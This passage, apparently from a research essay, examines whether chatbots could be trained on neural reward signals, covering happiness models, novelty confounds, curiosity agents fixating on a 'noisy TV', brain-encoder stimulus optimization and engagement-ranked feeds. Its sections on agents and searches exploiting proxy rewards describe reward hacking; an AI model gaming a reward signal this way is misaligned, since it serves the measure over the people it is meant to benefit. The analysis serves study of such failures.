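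CR is the amount the person received when they chose the certain option. EV is the average payoff of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus that average. The weights *w* measure how strongly each affects happiness. The forgetting factor λ averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had about 8 per cent of the effect of a pound just won.

In every experiment, the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. A high expectation made people happier while they waited, but lowered their happiness by more when the outcome arrived. Getting nothing lowered happiness if the alternative had been winning £2, and raised it if the alternative had been losing £2. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, and among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

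In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes predicted later happiness ratings, but a statistical test did not show that those events affected happiness through this activity. While people were considering how happy they were, activity in the right anterior insula correlated with their answer, but activity in the striatum did not. Developers who recorded the striatum would therefore get a signal related to recent good news, but could not assume that it measured how the person felt.

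Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the behavioural experiment with 50 people, following a plan registered in advance, in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. The model explained 54 per cent of the variation on average, and prediction errors again had more weight than expected value. But the original model no longer clearly beat its competitors. It best described only 26 per cent of participants, while a simpler model based on payoffs alone best described 20 per cent. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues warn that choices outside the laboratory rarely include an option with a guaranteed outcome, so the model may not apply to them.

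Their estimates can be applied to an example from the original paper, in which an airline warns of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay. Happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the average weights were 0.14 for certain amounts, 0.06 for expected value and 0.15 for prediction errors. If each hour of delay feels like losing a euro, announcing the one-hour delay without a warning changes happiness by −0.14. With the warning, passengers first expect −3 and then have a prediction error of +2 when the delay is only an hour, so happiness changes by 0.06 × (−3) + 0.15 × 2 = +0.12. By this calculation, they end up happier than if their flight had been on time. Rutledge and colleagues note that such a warning might have other bad consequences for the airline.

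The amount of money may matter less than the original experiment suggested. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. They could see each car's randomly varying prize before they bet, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Surprise about whether their car won predicted their happiness much better than surprise about how many points they got. People took the prizes into account when choosing a car, so the result isn't due to inattention to the prizes. Blain and Rutledge conclude that how people learn about the world may affect their feelings more than the rewards they receive.

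These findings suggest that a neural reward signal could mislead by rising when someone's low expectations make an ordinary outcome feel good, or by staying flat while their circumstances improve. All of these experiments measured happiness over minutes, not satisfaction with life.

### Novelty and arousal

Prediction error at least distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. Other responses in the same regions do not require anything good to happen.

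Donoso cites a 2008 experiment by Bianca Wittmann and colleagues that links the ventral striatum to novelty-seeking. People chose among pictures to win money and tended to favour pictures they had not seen before, although novelty was unrelated to winning. This preference was associated with activity in the striatum. Donoso also says the amygdala helps register salience. A chatbot trained on signals from these regions could therefore earn more reward by being unfamiliar or striking, even when its advice was no better.

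Novelty can still be valuable, since people often ask a chatbot questions to learn something new. But it is a confound, because a false or useless claim can be as novel as a true and useful one, or more so.

Bodily measures have a similar weakness. In psychology experiments, erotic images and images of injuries both tend to widen the pupils and increase skin conductance more than neutral pictures do. These changes follow arousal, or how stirred up someone is, and give little indication of whether the experience is pleasant. Heart rate also rises with both excitement and fear, but less consistently, and it often slows at first when someone looks at an unpleasant picture. Donoso suggests that bodily measures such as these could reveal well-being, surprise, stress, attention, conflict or effort. A chatbot should increase well-being, but it can raise the same reading by causing stress.

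*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a view of curiosity in which people seek an intermediate level of arousal, looking for information to reduce uncertainty when arousal is too high and exploring when it is too low. A reward that kept rising with skin conductance would push people past that level.

Surprise is not always pleasant. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that people in perception studies tend to feel better when they predict correctly, while in gambling tasks their feelings depend on whether the surprise is a gain or a loss. A decoder that measured how large a surprise was, but not whether it was good or bad, would give a frightening false alarm a high score.

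### The noisy TV

Machine-learning researchers sometimes reward agents for surprise to make them explore. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. This works well in a maze, because each new corridor is surprising until the agent has seen it.

The method fails when something stays unpredictable forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents could produce surprising images at any time, and they learned to reach the maze's goal far more slowly. Some eventually learned to reach it consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

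*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested rewarding agents when their prediction errors fall. An agent's errors fall as it learns to predict a corridor, but they don't fall on random noise, so the noise earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this remedy.

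Changing the reward without addressing the noise helps less. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave agents in a maze a television they could watch at any moment, which showed a new random image each time. Both a standard novelty reward and an improved version were highest when agents watched the television, although agents with the improved version still did slightly better in the maze than an agent with no curiosity reward.

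Another remedy, suggested in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), is to reward an agent for changes in its prediction error. The agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses that gain when it looks away, so it has no reason to keep watching. The gains and losses cancel, as they do in the sum of prediction errors. If the developers ignored the losses, the problem would return, as it does when a neural signal registers only good surprises.

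The comparison with neural reward is limited because these small agents earned reward for their own surprise, whereas a chatbot would earn it for a person's. People also get bored with static, so the chatbot would have to keep showing them things they had not yet got used to in order to keep earning a novelty reward. Chatbots can easily generate new text for this purpose.

### Could several signals separate value from arousal?

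To address these problems, Donoso suggests using a scanner to monitor all the regions he recommends at once, along with the amygdala and insula. Researchers could then use some of the signals to control for novelty, salience, effort and the person's internal state, and treat what remained as a measure of value.

In principle this works. Suppose one signal responds equally to value *v* and arousal *a*, while a second responds fully to arousal but only by a fraction *k* to value:

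$$m_1 = v + a \qquad\qquad m_2 = kv + a$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the arousal, and *v* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *k*).

The two signals have to respond in clearly different proportions. If each contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the estimate of *v* has a standard deviation of √2/(1 − *k*). That is about 1.4 when the second signal does not respond to value, but about 14 when *k* is 0.9. Adding another signal that rises and falls with the first therefore helps very little.

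Researchers also have to know the proportions, which may differ between people. Donoso notes that each person's brain recordings are distinctive, and that combining them requires matching one person's signals to another's. A scalp headset misses the deeper regions, so the correction might be possible only for people in scanners.

To estimate the proportions, researchers would need examples in which value and arousal don't match, such as dull answers that solved someone's problem and thrilling ones that wasted their time. They would also need a way to tell which answers were valuable without relying on the signals they were trying to correct. They could ask people to judge the answers after calming down and trying the advice, though this takes longer than recording a reaction.

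Finally, the proportions would have to stay the same for the answers that training produces. If the first signal rose more steeply than the second at extreme levels of novelty, a correction that worked on ordinary answers would subtract too little from the most novel ones, and training would favour them.

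## Can a machine find stimuli that drive a chosen brain response?

Researchers can use a computer model to find pictures and sentences that raise activity in a chosen part of the brain, and they have confirmed the effect in monkeys and people. Most of the regions they have activated this way process images or language, but one, the amygdala, contributes to emotion. No published experiment appears to have done the same for the deep reward regions that Donoso wants to record.

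These experiments are relevant to the argument's third premise, that training can find outputs that raise the signal. They are closer to a chatbot's situation than the electrode experiments are, because the stimuli reach the brain through the eyes and ears.

### How the method works

Most of the experiments follow four steps:

1. Researchers fit an encoding model. People look at thousands of photographs in a scanner while fMRI records the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. A neural network trained on images turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describe its edges, textures and objects. A regression then finds how much weight each number needs in order to predict the voxel's response.
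2. A search looks for an input that makes the prediction as high as possible. It may pick the best item from a large library, adjust an image little by little, or breed new images from the most successful earlier ones.
3. The researchers show the result to a living subject, ideally one whose brain data did not train the model.
4. They compare the measured response with responses to other stimuli.

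If *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers for an input *x* and *w* holds the weights, then the predicted response and the input that the search is looking for are:

$$\hat{y}(x) = w^{\top} f(x) \qquad\qquad x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\, \hat{y}(x)$$

The predictions are good but far from perfect, even for the visual cortex, where they work best. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested several encoding models on four people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs. Their best model explained 45 to 65 per cent of the variation not due to noise in the recordings. A simpler version trained on only 550 photographs explained 34 to 45 per cent.

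If the optimized picture produces a stronger response than a neutral one in the last step, the experiment shows only that the method can raise the response. To show that the method can push the response beyond its normal range, the optimized picture has to produce a stronger response than the best natural pictures available.

### The founding experiments

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed that optimized images could drive chosen neural sites in monkeys. They recorded from about a hundred sites in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques. They fitted an encoding model to the responses and used it to synthesize images, many of which looked like abstract textures. At a typical site, the synthetic images produced a response about 39 per cent above the strongest response to any natural image in the test. The researchers also tried to excite one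 site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched for such images in the same year without using an encoding model. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of vision that responds to objects and faces. An image generator produced a batch of pictures, and the monkey looked at them. A genetic algorithm then selected pictures based on the neuron's firing rate, and combined and mutated them to make the next batch. The pictures gradually developed shapes that the neuron responded to, some of which resembled parts of faces or bodies. Many neurons fired more for the evolved pictures than for large sets of natural ones.

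This closed loop needed no theory of what the neuron preferred, but it did need a live neuron for every batch.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to human language in 2024. Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to their responses using features from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The encoding model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.38 with the measured responses. The team then searched some 1.8 million sentences for those with high or low predicted responses in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to speech and writing. In three new people, the response to the high-prediction "drive" sentences was about 86 per cent higher than the response to ordinary sentences, and the response to the low-prediction "suppress" sentences was about 98 per cent lower.

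This result is the most relevant to chatbots, because the stimuli were short pieces of text and the model was built without data from the people who read them. The drive sentences tended to be surprising, with odd grammar or an unusual meaning, but were not complete gibberish. The suppress sentences were mostly plain and predictable. A chatbot rewarded for activity in the language network would therefore learn to write strangely. However, activity in that network reflects the work of understanding a sentence and does not measure value, so the experiment does not show whether text could drive reward regions as strongly.

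### Optimized pictures in human scanners

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used fMRI to test synthetic images on people. They trained an encoding model on two hours of film clips. To make each image, they started with plain grey and changed it 2,500 times, each time in whatever direction raised the predicted response. They made images for five visual regions, including three that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. The images for the face region filled with pieces of faces, although the researchers had not told the program to draw any.

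Shinkle and Lescroart report separate results for two people, in whom four of the five regions each responded more to the images made for that region than to images made for the others. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in only one for the other. They then made new images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four other people. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to their own images.

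The images therefore worked on people whose brains the model had never seen. But they were compared only with other synthetic images, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have outperformed good photographs. The optimization also subtracted the features that all five regions had in common, to increase the contrast between regions rather than maximize the response in any one of them.

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, did make the comparison with photographs. They targeted the amygdala, which is much more closely tied to emotion and is one of the deep structures that Donoso would monitor. They searched over compact image descriptions from a pretrained model of vision and language, and a separate image generator turned the result into a realistic picture.

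The researchers began with 65 photographs for which the model predicted almost no amygdala response. From each they made one image to raise the response and another to lower it. The images meant to raise it mostly turned into faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Those meant to lower it turned into buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures without people. For comparison, the researchers also picked from 72,000 photographs the 65 with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest.

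Six new people then saw all 325 pictures twice in a scanner. The optimized high images produced a clearly stronger amygdala response than the neutral photographs they had started from, but did no better than the best natural photographs (*p* = 0.87). The optimized low images produced a weaker average response than the neutral photographs, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.088).

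With only six people, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either kind of picture. The main statistical test also averaged the six people's responses and treated the pictures as the sample, so it gives more information about how the effect varies between pictures than between people. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more data from a single person might do better than the group model they used. They also stopped each search at 95 per cent of the predicted gain, because later images lost the features of the original photograph and became very similar to one another.

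The optimized high images produced stronger activity than the best natural photographs in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, which the search had not targeted. Donoso would treat activity there as a sign of value. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the region helps the brain recognize objects, and that it was more active because the slightly unnatural pictures were harder to recognize. If they are right, a decoder that treated orbitofrontal activity as value would have rewarded the pictures for being hard to recognize.

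The same paper describes images for six visual regions, but the researchers checked those only with a second encoding model, not in a scanner. The images varied from person to person. For example, for two of the eight people, the top images for the face region often showed young children, as did the photographs with the highest predicted response. If such predictions hold up in a scanner, a system with access to someone's brain data could tailor its outputs to that person.

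### MindPilot's two kinds of test

An fMRI scanner is too slow and expensive for most closed loops. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used EEG instead. It combines simulations with experiments on people, and the two provide very different evidence.

In the simulations, neural networks stood in for the brain. The researchers trained these proxy models on existing EEG recordings from ten people, using 17 electrodes at the back of the head. The proxies' predictions correlated with the real recordings at 0.28 to 0.34. Because of noise, even a perfect model would reach only about 0.39. The program then searched for images whose simulated EEG resembled the response to a target image. Average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. Because the proxy both guided the search and supplied the EEG used for scoring,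 these results show only that the search algorithm works.

In the live experiment, ten people each spent a minute memorizing a target image and then looked at other images for five seconds at a time. The program compared the EEG response to each image with the target response and used the result to choose or generate the next images. The participants also rated how similar each image was to the target image. The program did not use these ratings, but they rose over ten rounds.

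This is evidence that a live EEG signal can steer an image generator. But the target was the pattern of brain activity that goes with a particular picture, and matching it does not show whether the person liked the picture. Li and colleagues also left four of the ten participants out of the analysis that compared EEG scores with ratings because their recordings were poor, and gave no numerical threshold for excluding them. They also skipped the usual method for removing the electrical traces of eye and muscle movements, to keep the processing fast. Some of the feedback may therefore have come from the participants' eyes or faces rather than their brains.

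A separate experiment tried to make people feel better. Participants rated emotional pictures from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and a program adapted the pictures to raise those ratings. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. The program did not use EEG, so the result does not show neural control of emotion.

### Videos that only a predictor has scored

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to video. It describes each video by a list of attributes, such as its subject, lighting, camera movement and the kind of event it shows. The program starts with 20 random descriptions, generates an image or video from each, and scores it with an encoding model. It keeps the best 30 per cent, swaps attributes between them, changes some at random, and repeats. It uses the first 400 evaluations to search for a good still image and another 200 to search for the best way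 to animate it for two seconds.

The targets were six regions that process faces, places, bodies, motion and social interaction. In one demonstration, the program had to begin with a picture of two stacked plasticine discs. When the target was a region involved in perceiving social interaction, the discs acquired face-like features and began to move in a coordinated way. When the target was a motion region, they moved a lot but looked less alive.

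Tang and colleagues compared their evolved videos with natural clips and with videos that neuroscientists had designed by hand to excite each region. On average, the evolved videos appear to have scored higher than about 99.8 per cent of the natural clips and 95.8 per cent of the hand-made ones. The scores came from the same encoding model that had guided the search. The paper presents the videos as predictions for future brain experiments, so it is unknown whether they would excite a person's brain more than an ordinary clip.

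An established method that follows the encoding model's gradient works for still images, but for video it produced meaningless clips that scored below the average natural clip. Evolutionary search succeeded, even though it needed only a score from the encoding model. Training a chatbot by reinforcement learning also requires only a score.

### TRIBE v2, a predictor of the whole brain

The encoding models in these experiments each handled one kind of stimulus, such as images or sentences. A more general predictor could supply the neural term in Donoso's formula without anyone entering a scanner. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes one called TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues built at Meta. The company has released the model and its code, and in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) it calls the model a "digital twin of human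 neural activity".

TRIBE v2 takes any combination of a video, its sound and a transcript of the speech. Three existing AI models, one each for images, sound and text, convert these inputs into lists of numbers twice a second. Another network combines the three streams over a 100-second window and predicts the fMRI signal once a second. The prediction covers 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels in eight deeper structures, including the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. The cortex includes the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal areas, so the model has outputs in all three regions that Donoso recommends.

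d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people, who had watched films and television or listened to stories. They then tested it on another 695 people. In the cleanest of the test datasets, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, which was twice the figure for the median participant. In other words, the model was a better guide to how people in general would respond to a film than a brain scan of one typical viewer was. Even so, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the average response.

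The model is much weaker in the deeper brain structures, which matter most for reward. Its correlations there were two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still better than chance in most of these structures. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the correlation, so it would be four to nine times smaller. More data may help, since accuracy in the cortex improved with each additional hour of recordings, without any sign of levelling off. Training the model further on up to an hour of a new person's recordings also improved its predictions for that person.

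Other limits would affect a chatbot trained on the model's predictions. To test written sentences, d'Ascoli and colleagues converted them to speech, so a developer who used the model to score chatbot answers would have to assume that people respond similarly to reading and listening. The model also treats the brain as a passive observer. It would predict the same average response to an answer about sleeping before an interview whether or not the listener had an interview the next day, even though the answer would be much more valuable to a listener who did.

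### From predicted brain activity to a more memorable video

Dang, He and colleagues (2026) have already used TRIBE v2 as a source of reward in *From Seeing to Remembering*, though they rewarded memorability rather than pleasantness. Their system, MemCrafter, is the closest of these experiments to Donoso's plan of optimizing outputs against a predicted brain response.

The researchers began with 1,485 videos whose memorability earlier research had measured. TRIBE v2 predicted the brain response to each video, and the researchers averaged the prediction within each of 200 regions of the cortex. They then fitted a regression on some of the videos to predict memorability from the 200 averages. On 297 held-out videos, the predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with measured memorability.

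A language model writes a description, a video generator makes a video from it, and TRIBE v2 and the regression then score the video. The language model uses the score and information about which brain regions contributed to it to rewrite the description. A second AI model checks that the video still shows what the user asked for. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the video with the best combined score for memorability and faithfulness.

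The changes it made resembled common advertising techniques. One user requested a red fox leaping through deep snow. The final description was of a close-up of the fox leaping "in one sudden burst" and plunging face-first into a drift. Across many videos, close-ups and sudden movement correlated with higher predicted memorability.

Dang and colleagues then tested 30 people, who watched a long stream of clips and pressed a key whenever they recognized one. On the second showing, they recognized 85 per cent of MemCrafter's videos and 77 per cent of videos from Seedance 2.5, a statistically significant difference. Seedance 2.5 is a commercial generator that had received the same requests and an instruction to make the result memorable.

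Nobody recorded the viewers' brains, so the experiment confirms an effect on memory but not the predicted brain response that was supposed to cause it. The two sets of videos also came from different generators, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a signal derived from predicted brain activity guided a machine towards videos that people remembered well. The features it favoured, suddenness and closeness, could also raise arousal.

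### Exploiting the brain or exploiting the predictor

When a search raises a predicted response, the gain can come from two sources. The stimulus may really excite the brain more, or the predictor may be wrong about it. If *y* is the true response and *e* is the predictor's error, then the predicted gain of an optimized stimulus *x*\* over an ordinary one *x*<sub>0</sub> is:

$$\hat{y}(x^{*}) - \hat{y}(x_{0}) = \big[\,y(x^{*}) - y(x_{0})\,\big] + \big[\,e(x^{*}) - e(x_{0})\,\big]$$

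The optimizer uses only the total on the left-hand side, regardless of how that total divides. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images.

To separate the two, researchers have to show both stimuli to people and measure *y*. If the predictor predicts that a video will raise the response by 2 points, a measured rise of 1.8 in new viewers would mean the search mostly found a real effect on the brain, while a rise of 0.2 would mean it mostly found a weakness in the predictor. Ponce's monkey experiments didn't need this test because the neuron's own firing rate guided the search, without a predictor.

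Checking images with a second predictor is cheaper than running new brain scans, but it is a weaker test because it misses errors that both predictors share. The two encoding models in NeuroVolve learned from brain scans of the same eight people looking at the same kind of photograph, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. In the amygdala experiment, the second model also helped choose the final images, so the scanner was the only independent test.

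In MemCrafter's results, the size of the improvement depended on which predictor scored the videos. Compared with the same video generator using the original requests, optimization raised the system's own memorability score from 0.76 to 0.91. The score from a separate memorability predictor, not used in the search, rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. The two scores may be scaled differently, so the difference between the gains does not directly measure error, but it is what one would expect if part of the improvement existed only in the system's own score.

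Researchers can make a search less likely to exploit the encoding model. Shinkle and Lescroart randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled their images during optimization, so that the search would not favor patterns that fooled the network only in one exact position. Chen and colleagues used an image generator that produces realistic pictures, and Tang and colleagues allowed only videos that a generator could make from a list of ordinary attributes. These restrictions keep the search closer to images and videos for which the encoding model is reliable.

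Stimuli that drive a brain response more effectively are not necessarily better for the viewer. When a search exploits errors in the predictor, it produces a stimulus that is predicted to work but leaves the viewer unmoved. A more accurate predictor would reduce this failure, but it would also make it easier to find stimuli that move viewers without benefiting them. A scan cannot detect this second failure, because the brain response is real. Researchers also need to ask people what they think of the stimulus afterwards, or find out whether it did them any good.

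### No demonstration yet in the reward system

The experiments differ in what they targeted and whether they compared the result with the best natural stimuli:

| Experiment | Target | Measured in living subjects? | Stronger than natural stimuli? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | Area V4 | Yes, three monkeys | Yes, by about 39% |
| Ponce and colleagues | Inferior temporal cortex | Yes, monkeys | Yes, for many neurons |
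| Tuckute and colleagues | Language network | Yes, new people | Stronger than ordinary sentences |
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Five visual regions | Yes, including new people | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Amygdala | Yes, six new people | No, about the same as the best photographs |
| Chen and colleagues | Six visual regions | No, second predictor only | Predicted, in most cases |
| Li and colleagues | EEG pattern for a chosen image | Yes, ten people | Not tested |
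| Tang and colleagues | Six visual and social regions | No, same predictor | Stronger than most, by prediction |
| Dang and colleagues | Memorability score from the cortex | Memory only, in 30 people | Not tested |

Only recordings from monkeys' visual neurons clearly show optimized stimuli driving a response beyond its natural range. None of the experiments described here targeted the ventral striatum, and no published work seems to show that optimized pictures, sounds or text can drive it, or any other deep reward region, more strongly than the best natural media. The closest is the amygdala experiment, in which the optimized pictures only matched good photographs.

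This gap is only weak evidence that such stimuli are impossible, because researchers have barely looked for them. Most of this work comes from vision science, which has plentiful brain data and accurate encoding models. Anyone can use TRIBE v2 to optimize videos for a predicted accumbens response, but its predictions for that region are much poorer, so a search would be more likely to exploit the model's errors.

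A convincing test would scan new people while they watch both the optimized videos and the natural clips with the highest predicted accumbens response. It would have to rule out arousal and novelty as explanations, and repeat the videos over several days to see whether the effect wears off. Viewers would also need to report separately whether they enjoyed the videos and whether they wanted to see more, since the answers can differ.

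Training on a neural signal could go wrong even without stimuli more powerful than those in ordinary media, which may already contain plenty of material that triggers the signal. In the amygdala experiment, the search turned many photographs that were expected to leave people unmoved into faces with bared teeth. These faces evoked no stronger a response than the best photographs in the collection, but a considerably stronger one than the pictures they replaced.

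## What has optimizing feeds for engagement shown?

Social media companies have for years used people's reactions to choose which posts and videos to show. Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform longer, but it also favours angry and hostile posts, and users say they would rather not see some of the political posts it selects. Its average effect on well-being appears to be small. Feeds learn from behaviour rather than brain activity, but brain scans can forecast some of that behaviour, so a system trained on neural reward signals could favour similar material.

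### How a feed scores a post

A feed has to choose from far more posts than anyone can read. On Twitter, now called X, people write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The ranking system picks some candidates, predicts how the user will react to each, and combines the predictions into a score. In its simplest form:

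$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(x)$$

*P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k* on post *x*, such as liking or replying to it. The weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is how much that action counts. A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weights.

In January 2018, Facebook reorganized its News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the point values for each type of interaction from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, adds that Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the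 same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

A like counts for 1 point and a significant comment for 30, whether the comment is kind or insulting. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.4. A divisive article with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a significant comment scores 1.22, about three times as much. If the user would be arguing with strangers, the multiplier cuts the article's score to 0.37, below the photo's.

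Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Many cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text still earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the company did not appear to have asked about the content of the posts or comments.

### What Facebook's researchers found

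Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve users' well-being, and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. The company was also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. By the company's own measures, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report a decline in time spent, while Metz, citing a 2019 internal note, reports that people spent more time on their News Feeds.

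But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts listed things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that, among links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers, posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

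Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial Goodhart, because the parties and publishers had their own goals and learned what the measure rewarded.

These complaints are imperfect evidence. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party has reasons to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Facebook's own tests are more persuasive. The ranking gave extra weight to posts likely to draw shares or comments further down a chain of reshares. When staff reduced this weight for civic and health information, less false content spread. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but according to an internal memo he would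 not launch it if it greatly reduced engagement.

Facebook also cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and planned to cut it to zero in late 2020.

### Did users want the posts they were shown?

A feed full of anger might simply reflect its users' tastes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The recent tweets served as a baseline that already reflected the user's choice of whom to follow.

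The participants then read both sets in random order, without labels, and answered questions about each tweet. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD) of the baseline:

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
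| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Readers also felt sadder and more anxious. Since happiness rose too, the ranking may have favoured tweets that provoked any emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, much as ranking by skin conductance would.

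People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement gave some indication of what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred the ones that the ranking had not chosen. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent did not reveal this failure.

Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person said they most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated preferences are therefore an imperfect target too. The audit covers only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

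In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with the values people say they hold, such as caring, tradition or achievement. Among 715 American users of X, posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

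Replies are the likely cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but often replied to things they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour came from 149 people. If they are right, one heavily weighted signal made a feed conflict with its users' values, even though the more common signals matched those values. The weight α on the neural signal in Donoso's formula could have the same effect.

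### A model of engaging more and benefiting less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even when a platform's only aim is to help its users. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

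In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the person really wants. Someone scrolls through a series of items:

- Each item is worth *v* on average while the reflective side is still interested, and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
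- Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability *p*, and the person then moves on to the next item without thinking.

A visit therefore has a stretch that the person wants, followed by a stretch in which they keep scrolling on impulse. The wanted stretch lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and the unwanted one lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected session length *T* and net benefit *S* are:

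$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both are zero. With *v* at 2, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.9, making the items more tempting without making them better has these effects:

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse (*p*) | Mean items viewed | Mean net benefit |
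|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only *p*, engagement is highest exactly where the person's benefit reaches zero. Slightly more temptation would make the person quit altogether.

Better content also lengthens sessions. If *p* is zero and *q* rises to 0.95, the person again views 20 items on average, but the benefit is now 20. A platform that recorded only session length could not tell these two users apart.

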